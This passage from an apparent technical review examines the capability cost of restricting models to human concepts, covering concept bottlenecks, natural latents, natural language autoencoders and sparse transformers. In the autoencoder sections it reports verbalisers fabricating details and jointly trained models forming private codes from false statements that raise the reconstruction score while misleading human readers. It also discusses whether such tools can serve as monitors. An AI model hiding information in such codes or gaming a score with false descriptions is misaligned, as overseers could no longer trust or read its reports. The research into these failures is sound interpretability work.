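| Objects and animals (aPY) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

On aPY, the penalty nearly closes the gap with the unconstrained network. An ideal predictor could never gain from discarding information, so the improvement must come from better learning with limited data. Galliamov and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument. But on AwA2, the penalty lowers the accuracy of several other bottleneck designs.

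The bird results also show that a sufficiency shortfall can be a poor predictor of accuracy. If Galliamov and colleagues used the standard attributes, which determine the species, the shortfall is zero, yet an accuracy gap of about 19 points remains.

Espinosa Zarlenga instead concludes from this distinction that a useful model with an incomplete vocabulary needs some way to carry the missing information, because minimal scores guarantee a loss of accuracy. He proposes putting this information in a residual $R$, separate from the concept values. The residual is sufficient if $I(Y;R \mid C)$ is close to $I(Y;X \mid C)$, meaning that it supplies nearly all the information about the target that the input contains and the concepts lack.

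He proves that a simple training method achieves this under certain assumptions. During training, the developer sets all the concepts to their true values, leaves the residual as the network computed it, and minimises the log loss on the target. For a given residual, the lowest possible loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises the information the residual provides about the target that the concepts don't. In the four-class example, a residual that repeated the colour would leave the loss at 1 bit, while one that encoded shape would reduce it to 0. The proof assumes that setting the concepts leaves the residual unchanged, that the output network can represent the true probabilities, and that training finds the minimum for the true data distribution.

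Espinosa Zarlenga tested the method on the bird task with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to prevent leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well and used them similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs that the output layer weighted most heavily for each species were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two bottleneck models trained from different random seeds. Without the new training loss, the overlap between the model with additional activations and the bottleneck was only 2.0.

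These are good reasons to prefer the model with a residual for identifying birds, but most of the 25.7-point improvement presumably comes from information that the 22 concepts don't express. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete vocabulary, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, but seems to be confusing the prediction with the correct answer. If a model's output depends only on the named concepts, they account for its prediction, even when they are a poor guide to the species. For measuring the capability lost by restricting a model to human concepts, the 73.3% shows what a partly constrained model can do, and $I(Y;R \mid C)$ measures how much information about $Y$ the residual adds to the concepts. That quantity could grow across generations without any loss of accuracy.

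### Natural latents

Whether a shortfall persists as models improve depends partly on whether stronger models use concepts that people lack. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a concept in one world model must also be available in another. Their theory concerns latents, variables such as the temperature of a gas that a model uses to explain its observations.

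Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, and $\Lambda$ a latent. It is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, each with an allowed error in bits:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}}$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon_{\text{red}} \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Mediation means that the latent explains everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. Temperature approximately satisfies both for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either region gives the temperature, and after that, measuring the molecules in one region adds almost no information about those in the other.

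Mediation is the sufficiency condition with one part of the world as the input and the other as the target. If $X_1$ determines $\Lambda$ exactly, predicting $X_2$ from $\Lambda$ alone has a shortfall of at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, however capable the unconstrained predictor is. A predictor restricted to a human vocabulary of good natural latents would therefore lose little on this kind of prediction, even in later generations of models.

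Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns any latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation and any latent $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

With no errors, $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent given $\Lambda$, but redundancy requires both to give the same value of $\Lambda'$. Two independent variables can always agree only if they have just one possible value. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains that a mediator contains essentially all the information that the two parts share.

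Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is 0. The majority in one batch nearly always matches that in the other, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to specify it.

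A person's natural latent is therefore a function of the AI's latents, as long as the AI's latents explain what the two parts of the world have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. An AI could use $X_1$ itself as its latent, since $X_1$ trivially explains everything it shares with $X_2$, or it could use $X_2$. To be computable from any latent the AI might choose, a person's latent must therefore be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

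The guarantee holds in only one direction. An AI's latent might include the position of every molecule in a gas as well as its temperature, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those positions can be expressed in human terms. The two latents determine each other only if the AI's is natural too. The theorem also shows that a translation exists but gives no way to find it. If the AI stored the temperature in encrypted form, the translation would exist but might be impossible to compute in practice. The same difficulty led Xu and colleagues to V-information.

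### When natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* links the two conditions to older definitions of common information and notes that typical distributions, including all nondegenerate Gaussian ones, have no exact natural latent. If two sensors record the same fair coin flip, the result of the flip is an exact natural latent. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, none remains if one sensor makes a mistake 1% of the time. The accurate sensor's reading still satisfies mediation, but its redundancy error is 0.08 bits.

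Small errors don't necessarily make a latent interesting. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, observes that two trivial choices are always available: a constant, which suits variables that share almost nothing, and a copy of one variable, which suits variables that are almost identical. The better of the two has an error of at most

$$\min\bigl[I(X_1;X_2),\; H(X_1 \mid X_2),\; H(X_2 \mid X_1)\bigr]$$

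For the two sensors this is 0.08 bits, so copying a sensor would give a smaller error than a theorem that guarantees a latent with an error of 0.5 bits.

Many plausible examples satisfy only a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates it with a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. An observer who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that a nearby deterministic latent must then exist, such as whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror fogs. This problem took researchers more than a year to solve. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof contained an error, and *Small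 Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which one of its steps had unbounded error.

In August 2026, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* announced a proof that Lorell produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 and showed that it cannot be below about 1.95. A constant of 96 is still so large that, in the two-sensor example, the theorem guarantees something better than copying a sensor only if a stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.0008 bits.

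A more serious limitation for comparing people with stronger AI systems is the assumption that both agents divide the world into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. A stronger system will often predict better than people, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that small disagreements can greatly change which latents are natural. Suppose a channel carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. The other agent has these probabilities reversed. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other. Yet for the first agent the whole message is very nearly an exact natural latent, while for the second the natural latent is empty.

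The post's partial fix is to construct each agent's latent by resampling the variables. In this example, the agents then disagree by only about 100 bits, on average, about what a given value of the latent implies for the channel, but the general bound worsens as the number of variables grows. A reader replied that the original behaviour may be correct, because one decisive experiment can change which concepts scientists use to describe the brain. If so, a more capable AI could abandon human concepts after learning a few crucial facts, and a small difference in predictive loss would not rule that out.

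## Rewriting activations in English and back

Ordinary English has a far larger vocabulary of concepts than any list of labelled features. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English and back. One language model, the verbaliser, describes the activation, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds it from that text alone. The accuracy of the rebuilt activation measures only loosely how much of a model's internal information fits into human words, and it does not yet measure lost capability.

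### Training and scoring

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation and adds a learned map that outputs a vector.

A model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it, so training began with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbaliser and reconstructor learned from pairs of activations and guesses. After this warm start, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for text that led to a small reconstruction error, and the reconstructor learned to reduce the same error. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its original writing style.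 The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the final score depends partly on when training stops. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

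The denominator can change the score even when the reconstructions are equally close. Researchers rescale the vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the squared error equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. An average cosine similarity of 0.9 therefore gives an average error of 0.2. If the average of the rescaled activations has length 0.6, the denominator is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and the score is 1 − 0.2/0.64, or 0.69. In a model whose activations are more alike, that average might have length 0.8. The denominator would then be 0.36, and the same cosine similarity would score only 0.44. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions by using the original model's denominator for all of them.

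Scores also depend on the text used for testing. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained an autoencoder for the small model Qwen3-1.7B on web pages and chats. The autoencoder scored 0.632 on new text of those kinds but only 0.304 on the model's own step-by-step reasoning about mathematics. A score from web text alone could therefore greatly overstate how well the method captures what a model represents while solving a problem.

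### Stronger and weaker models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.6. Their results conflict on whether stronger models are harder to put into words. The two Haiku models had similar scores during training, and Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout, as one would expect if stronger models were harder to describe. But the descriptions of Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of how much a reader could learn from them, which suggests that stronger models are easier to describe.

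Neither result settles the question. The three autoencoders used the same training data and the same relative depth in the network, but the researchers chose the training budget and settings separately for each model, and they warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of scale. Opus 4.6 may have needed more training, or its activations may be more similar to one another. A limit of about 500 tokens could also be more restrictive for a model that stores more in each activation, even if English can express all of it.

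The downstream tests have a different problem, because a capable verbaliser could do well on them by guessing the original text and reasoning from it, whether or not the activation held the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can probably infer more from the same clues.

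A description can also omit something that is easy to express. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, compared descriptions with linear probes (simple classifiers that read the activation directly) in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. A probe answered a yes-or-no question about a text's language correctly 99.5% of the time, while a reader of the descriptions was correct 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the reader's accuracy to 78.5%. English has names for the languages, so the original failure came from the training. On sums with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the first digit of the answer, but only 52% of descriptions contained it.

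Public models don't show a clear trend with size either. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders Anthropic released. They gave the descriptions to a language model and asked it about properties of the source text, such as topic or tense, and whether the original model would answer or refuse a request. They also checked the claims in each description against the source text.

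| Model described | Questions about the text (accuracy) | Model's behaviour (F1 score) | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 65.1% | 76.4% |

The larger Gemma model does better than the smaller one in every column, but Llama, the largest of the four, does much worse than the others at predicting behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same autoencoders on fine-tuned versions of the four models, and the variance explained fell noticeably only for Llama. This could be due to Llama's size or to something else about it.

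Using one autoencoder for several models removes some of these differences but adds others. Vitenko fitted linear maps that let the autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B work on activations from larger Qwen3 models. The full system scored 0.334 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.386 on one with 30 billion. The maps alone, without the text step, scored 0.584 and 0.686. The full system kept about 57% of the maps' score for the smaller model and 56% for the larger, so the larger model's higher score seems to come from a better map.

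Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to recover a short text from an activation, then tested how well another model could answer questions from the recovered text alone. This measure doesn't involve variance. When the same 4-billion-parameter model recovered the texts, scores on questions about the gist were 0.625 for activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.637 for those from Mistral-Small-24B, out of a maximum of 1. On questions about details, they were 0.623 and 0.640. The similar scores are mild evidence against a large effect of model size. But the questions cover only what the original text said, so any conclusions the larger model had drawn from it could be lost without lowering the score.

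### Ordinary meanings and private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) similarly found that the score for Qwen2.5-7B held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden.

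Editing the descriptions gives further evidence that the words have their usual meanings. At points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to continue its reasoning normally, Vitenko edited the descriptions to predict a phrase like "Wait, let me double-check that." Adding the resulting change to the activation raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. A random change of the same size had no such effect. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that in experiments like this, the edit's content may work much like an instruction in a prompt. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn English into a suitable change, which it could do even if the original description was wrong.

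Private codes can also consist of ordinary words. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor learned to rely on false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The false statements were therefore a private convention between the original reconstructor and the model that wrote them.

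A paraphrase test could miss such a convention. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "mirror" when a story contains a lamp. Changing "mirror" to "looking glass" might leave the reconstruction intact, but the text would still mislead a person. Nobody has shown that this happens in the autoencoders for full-sized models, so it would be useful to test them with a different reconstructor as well as with paraphrases.

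### False descriptions with good scores

Descriptions often contain false statements. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gives a musician's real name. The description is right that the text gives someone's "actual full name", but it includes three names, all wrong. Conveying the kind of sentence correctly may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about its details. Removing true claims damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

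Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, to test whether the details affected reconstruction. Reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The activation may not contain the details. Probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as the gist, so a verbaliser that always supplies details will often have to invent them.

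Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in September 2026 and found that the rate rose. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects into one index. The correlation between this index and the variance explained during training was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

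Half of that index measures bad writing, and two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues measured how much better the right answer could be predicted from a text's description than from the description of a closely related text with a different answer. This advantage grew from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. Variance explained can therefore rise as descriptions gain both useful information and false statements, so it's a poor measure of how truthfully they describe the activation.

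Two critiques from October 2026 explain why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a false description can be sufficient. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether an autoencoder's own reconstructor favours true descriptions over false ones. The correct description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

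Denamganaï's test uses the verbaliser's own description as the true one, although it may already contain errors. The test therefore shows that the reconstructor is insensitive to changes in individual claims, but it does not measure how often a person could recognise a fully accurate description.

In November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reported that the reconstruction score can keep improving while the descriptions become less useful. The tests included naming a technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem and identifying the period of a book. Scores on both rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving until training ended at step 500. The verbaliser may have replaced this information with details that help more with reconstruction.

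The same paper suggests that many of the false claims are avoidable. Another 50 training steps with an added reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Most other test results didn't get meaningfully worse, although the verbaliser became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

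### Information that earns no reward

A true and informative description can go unrewarded even when the reconstructor is perfect. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Both the activation and its reconstruction must have length 1.

Suppose the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right". The squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. Every other guess has the same average. Now suppose the verbaliser writes "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, which provides 1 bit of information. But a guess of "right" now has an error of either 0 or 4, and a guess of "up" always has an error of 2. The average is still 2, so the description does not increase the reward.

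The description "right or up" also provides 1 bit, but it lets the reconstructor point diagonally between the two, which reduces the error to 0.59 in both cases. "Right or left" doesn't reduce the error because the best reconstruction depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities, and the average of right and left is zero, just like the average of all four directions.

In general, if $\mu$ is the average of the activations that are possible given a description, the lowest expected error is

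$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

The length of $\mu$ is 0 for "horizontal" and about 0.71 for "right or up". A later layer might depend only on whether the activation is horizontal. The description "horizontal" would then preserve everything the model uses, while "right or up" would leave horizontal and vertical equally likely.

To reward descriptions like "horizontal", Lek and colleagues also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. Suppose the true direction is right, but noise has made the copy equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is about halfway between them, with a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out the upward direction, so the estimate moves towards right and the error falls. On the three open models, this method kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

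### From variance explained to lost capability

Variance explained gives equal weight to errors in every direction, but later layers may use some directions much more than others. Suppose 95% of the variance in a model's activations lies in directions that later layers ignore. A description that preserved only those directions would score 0.95 but ruin the model's predictions. The predictions would not change if the description instead preserved only the directions containing the other 5%, even though its score would fall to 0.05.

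*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) makes the same point and therefore tests reconstructions by running the rest of the network on them. Delisle and Tan's standard sparse autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained almost all of the variance but still added 0.115 nats of loss. A version that handled the dominant direction separately added 0.065 nats.

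To measure lost capability, researchers would have to replace the activations at every token position with reconstructions from text, run the remaining layers, and convert the increase in loss into compute. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a natural language autoencoder, so nobody knows how much lost capability a score of 0.7 corresponds to, in nats or compute.

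The closest experiment used the couplet whose rhyme Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered from "rabbit" to "mouse". They also tried replacing only the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description. Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse", but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The reconstruction may have lost something Opus 4.6 needed, or the plan may be stored at other positions or layers. The experiment doesn't measure how much capability is lost, because the researchers looked only at the rhyme and the activations they didn't replace could still carry information missing from the description. They also gave the reconstruction the original activation's length, which isn't in the description.

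Dingeto does report a loss in nats, but for a different constraint. He continued training Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept chosen words readable from its activations by simple probes. With 64 words, this raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which is within the margin of error. With 512 words and ten times the weight on the extra objective, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The model could still use all the other information in its activations, whereas a text bottleneck would remove whatever the description left out.

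The missing experiment looks feasible for a small open model. At 500 tokens per description, a test on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens would require about 64 million tokens of descriptions. A small added loss would not necessarily show that the descriptions captured what the model had computed, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers. If a description quoted enough of the original text, the reconstructor could repeat the computation and produce nearly the right activation.

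## Separating the price of human concepts from the price of any bottleneck

A published performance gap between a constrained and an unconstrained model usually combines two losses. Any narrow channel loses some information, and a channel limited to human concepts may lose more. Engineers can widen a channel, but that doesn't help if people have no concept for what the model needs to pass through it. An experimenter can separate the two losses by training four models on the same data with the same budget.

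### A four-way comparison

The figures below are invented. They use the same invented family as before, with 10²³ training operations.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Matched-compute fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 2.02 | 1 |
| Bottleneck with freely learned concepts | 2.05 | 0.40 |
| Human concepts plus a residual channel | 2.04 | 0.53 |
| Human concepts alone | 2.10 | 0.10 |

The freely learned bottleneck adds 0.03 nats. Its concepts need not mean anything to people, so this increase comes from the bottleneck's width and from training through it. Human concepts at the same width add another 0.05 nats, which comes from the human vocabulary, including any errors in detecting its concepts. The bottleneck reduces effective compute by a factor of 2.5, and the vocabulary reduces it by a further factor of 4. Researchers who trained only the models in the top and bottom rows would wrongly attribute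 the whole tenfold reduction to human concepts.

Removing the residual channel raises the loss by 0.06 nats. This is slightly more than the increase due to the vocabulary alone, because the residual was also compensating for the bottleneck's narrowness. The remaining gap of 0.02 nats between the model with a residual and the unconstrained model is the performance a developer gives up by using a partly constrained model. That gap could be close to zero even with a useless vocabulary, since all the information could flow through the residual.

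For a fair comparison, the learned and human bottlenecks need the same width and the same number of active concepts. Concept labels are extra training data, so the two models without a human vocabulary should also learn to predict them on a side branch, like the control network of Koh and colleagues. The experimenter also has to retrain the model without its residual. If the residual were only switched off after training, the measured drop in capability would include damage from layers that had learned to rely on it.

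Existing studies contain only some of these models in their main comparisons:

| Study | No bottleneck | Learned concepts | Human concepts plus residual | Human concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Madsen and colleagues (Steerling-8B) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Skirzyński and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Espinosa Zarlenga | No | No | Yes | Yes |
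| Gao and colleagues (GPT-2) | Yes | Yes | No | Approximately |
| *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* | Yes | Yes | No | Approximately |

The lack of a comparison with a learned bottleneck probably matters little for the bird models. Eight yes-or-no features can distinguish 200 species, and the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues has 112. A freely learned bottleneck of that size should lose almost no accuracy, so nearly all of the bird models' gap must come from the vocabulary, the detection of its concepts, or training. In language models, a few dozen features have to represent everything in an activation, so the bottleneck's narrowness alone can substantially reduce performance.

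### From features to written explanations

The sparse autoencoder that cut GPT-4 to a tenth of its effective compute is a learned bottleneck, so that figure measures the capability lost to sparse reconstruction. The autoencoder's training does not reward features for being meaningful to people. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size, with one active feature at a time, could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own feature. The measured capability loss would then be zero, even though the features would explain nothing.

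They also tried to measure how much capability is lost by keeping only what people can explain. For each feature of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a program collected up to 16 passages where the feature was active. It cut each passage to the shortest ending that still activated the feature at half strength or more, then tested which tokens in that ending it could swap for padding. The resulting explanation is a set of short token patterns with wildcards. One explanation's predictions of activity were right 97% of the time and covered 56% of the feature's activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

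The researchers then computed each feature's value from its explanation alone, decoded these values into an activation, and ran the rest of the model. To limit the damage from overly broad explanations, they multiplied each simulated value $s$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

where $a$ is the feature's true value. Suppose an explanation predicts a value of 1 at ten positions, and the feature is really 2 at four of them and 0 at the other six. The factor is 8/10, so the simulated value shrinks to 0.8.

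The simulated features gave a lower loss than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, and the loss fell further with larger dictionaries and fewer active features. Allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes token-pattern explanations worse, which complicates using reconstruction as a proxy for lost capability. An autoencoder tuned to lose as little capability as possible at the bottleneck could lose more when its features are restricted to human concepts.

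*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* used English sentences instead of token patterns. Paulo and Belrose replaced one MLP of Pythia-160M with a transcoder of 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and Llama 3 8B used the explanation and the text to rate how active the feature should be, from 0 to 10. The ratings were badly calibrated, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often each feature takes each value.

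With the transcoder alone, the model predicted text about as well as a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through its training. With every feature simulated from English, it matched one from 10–15% of the way through, about the same as with the MLP's output set to zero, so the explanations preserved almost nothing of what the MLP contributed. These percentages are rough. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually worse than a model whose training was planned to end there, so the true matched-compute fractions are likely to be lower. The transcoder also had a linear path around its features, which let a little information bypass the bottleneck.

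The main problem was false alarms. A simulator that classified 99% of inactive features correctly would still wrongly switch on about 330 of them per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The real simulator classified about 80% correctly, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling removed many of these but also switched off features that should have been active.

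The drop from 25% to 10–15% is thus the loss from using single-sentence explanations applied by an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss might be much smaller if a person applied better explanations. Current models could write and apply far more specific ones, though the test takes a lot of compute. Simulating every feature for 10,000 prompts took 327 million predictions, each for a single token.

### Sparse weights without a vocabulary

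A constraint can also make models simpler without specifying which concepts they use. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The parts of the model needed for a task, called circuits, were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. The average covers 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

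Some recognisable concepts appeared anyway. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and includes one neuron that detects quotes and another that distinguishes single quotes from double quotes. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit a bracket, and it did. A similarly capable ordinary model made the same mistake.

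The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute than ordinary models of comparable capability. None of the extra compute comes from restricting the models to human concepts, because their training doesn't refer to human concepts. Much of it may not come from requiring simplicity either, since the researchers attribute part of the inefficiency to neurons that die during training and to hardware that handles sparse weights poorly. They found that larger models improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but they had not managed to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

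Simple circuits also don't guarantee that people can describe the parts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for where each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. Many of those weights barely affect the model, and about a quarter of the influential weights passed.

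### How leakage hides the cost

With leakage, a model that appears to use only human concepts also uses information those concepts don't capture. Any accuracy it gains from that information is wrongly credited to the concepts, so the measured capability loss from restricting the model to them is too small.

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores for this, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines as follows. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept $\hat C$ holds about the target $Y$, compared with the true concept $C$. The score divides it by the target's entropy and counts negative values as zero, as the subscript + indicates:

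$$\text{concept-task leakage} = \frac{\bigl[\,I(\hat C; Y) - I(C; Y)\,\bigr]_{+}}{H(Y)}$$

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts hold about each other, relative to the geometric mean of their entropies:

$$\text{inter-concept leakage} = \frac{\bigl[\,I(\hat C_1; \hat C_2) - I(C_1; C_2)\,\bigr]_{+}}{\sqrt{H(\hat C_1)\,H(\hat C_2)}}$$

In the earlier example with four classes, suppose the colour score also encodes shape. It carries 2 bits of information about the class, while the true colour carries 1, so concept-task leakage is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. If the vocabulary also includes shape, the colour and shape scores share 1 bit although the true concepts share none, and inter-concept leakage is 1/√2, or 0.71. Inter-concept leakage can hide poor detection, because a model that misreads one concept can recover it from the others, as *Improving ARDS Diagnosis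 Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes.

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs on their robot task, using the list of concepts that people would make from a sample.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model (a learned vector per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
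| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The two designs that leak most come closest to the unconstrained network's 88%, as one would expect if leakage hides the loss of capability. The leakage scores come from one training run each, so small differences mean little. The scores also miss models that bypass the concepts, such as the energy-based model in the bottom row. Until someone corrects a concept, that model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image, so its leakage score is almost zero.

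Leakage scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the formula divides by the entropy of the target. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports average concept-task leakage of 0.157 and 0.184 for two collections of models on the AwA2 animal dataset. These scores are about three times the standard bottleneck's score on robots. But AwA2 has 50 classes, so 0.157 could mean up to 0.9 bits of leakage per concept, compared with about 0.05 bits for the robots.

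A third measure needs no estimate of mutual information. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max\bigl(A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{optimal}},\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $A_{\text{optimal}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. In one clothing dataset, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all share the concept "tops". If the three were equally common, no predictor could use that concept to correctly identify more than a third of them. A bottleneck model that correctly identified 80% would have about 47 percentage points of surplus accuracy on those images.

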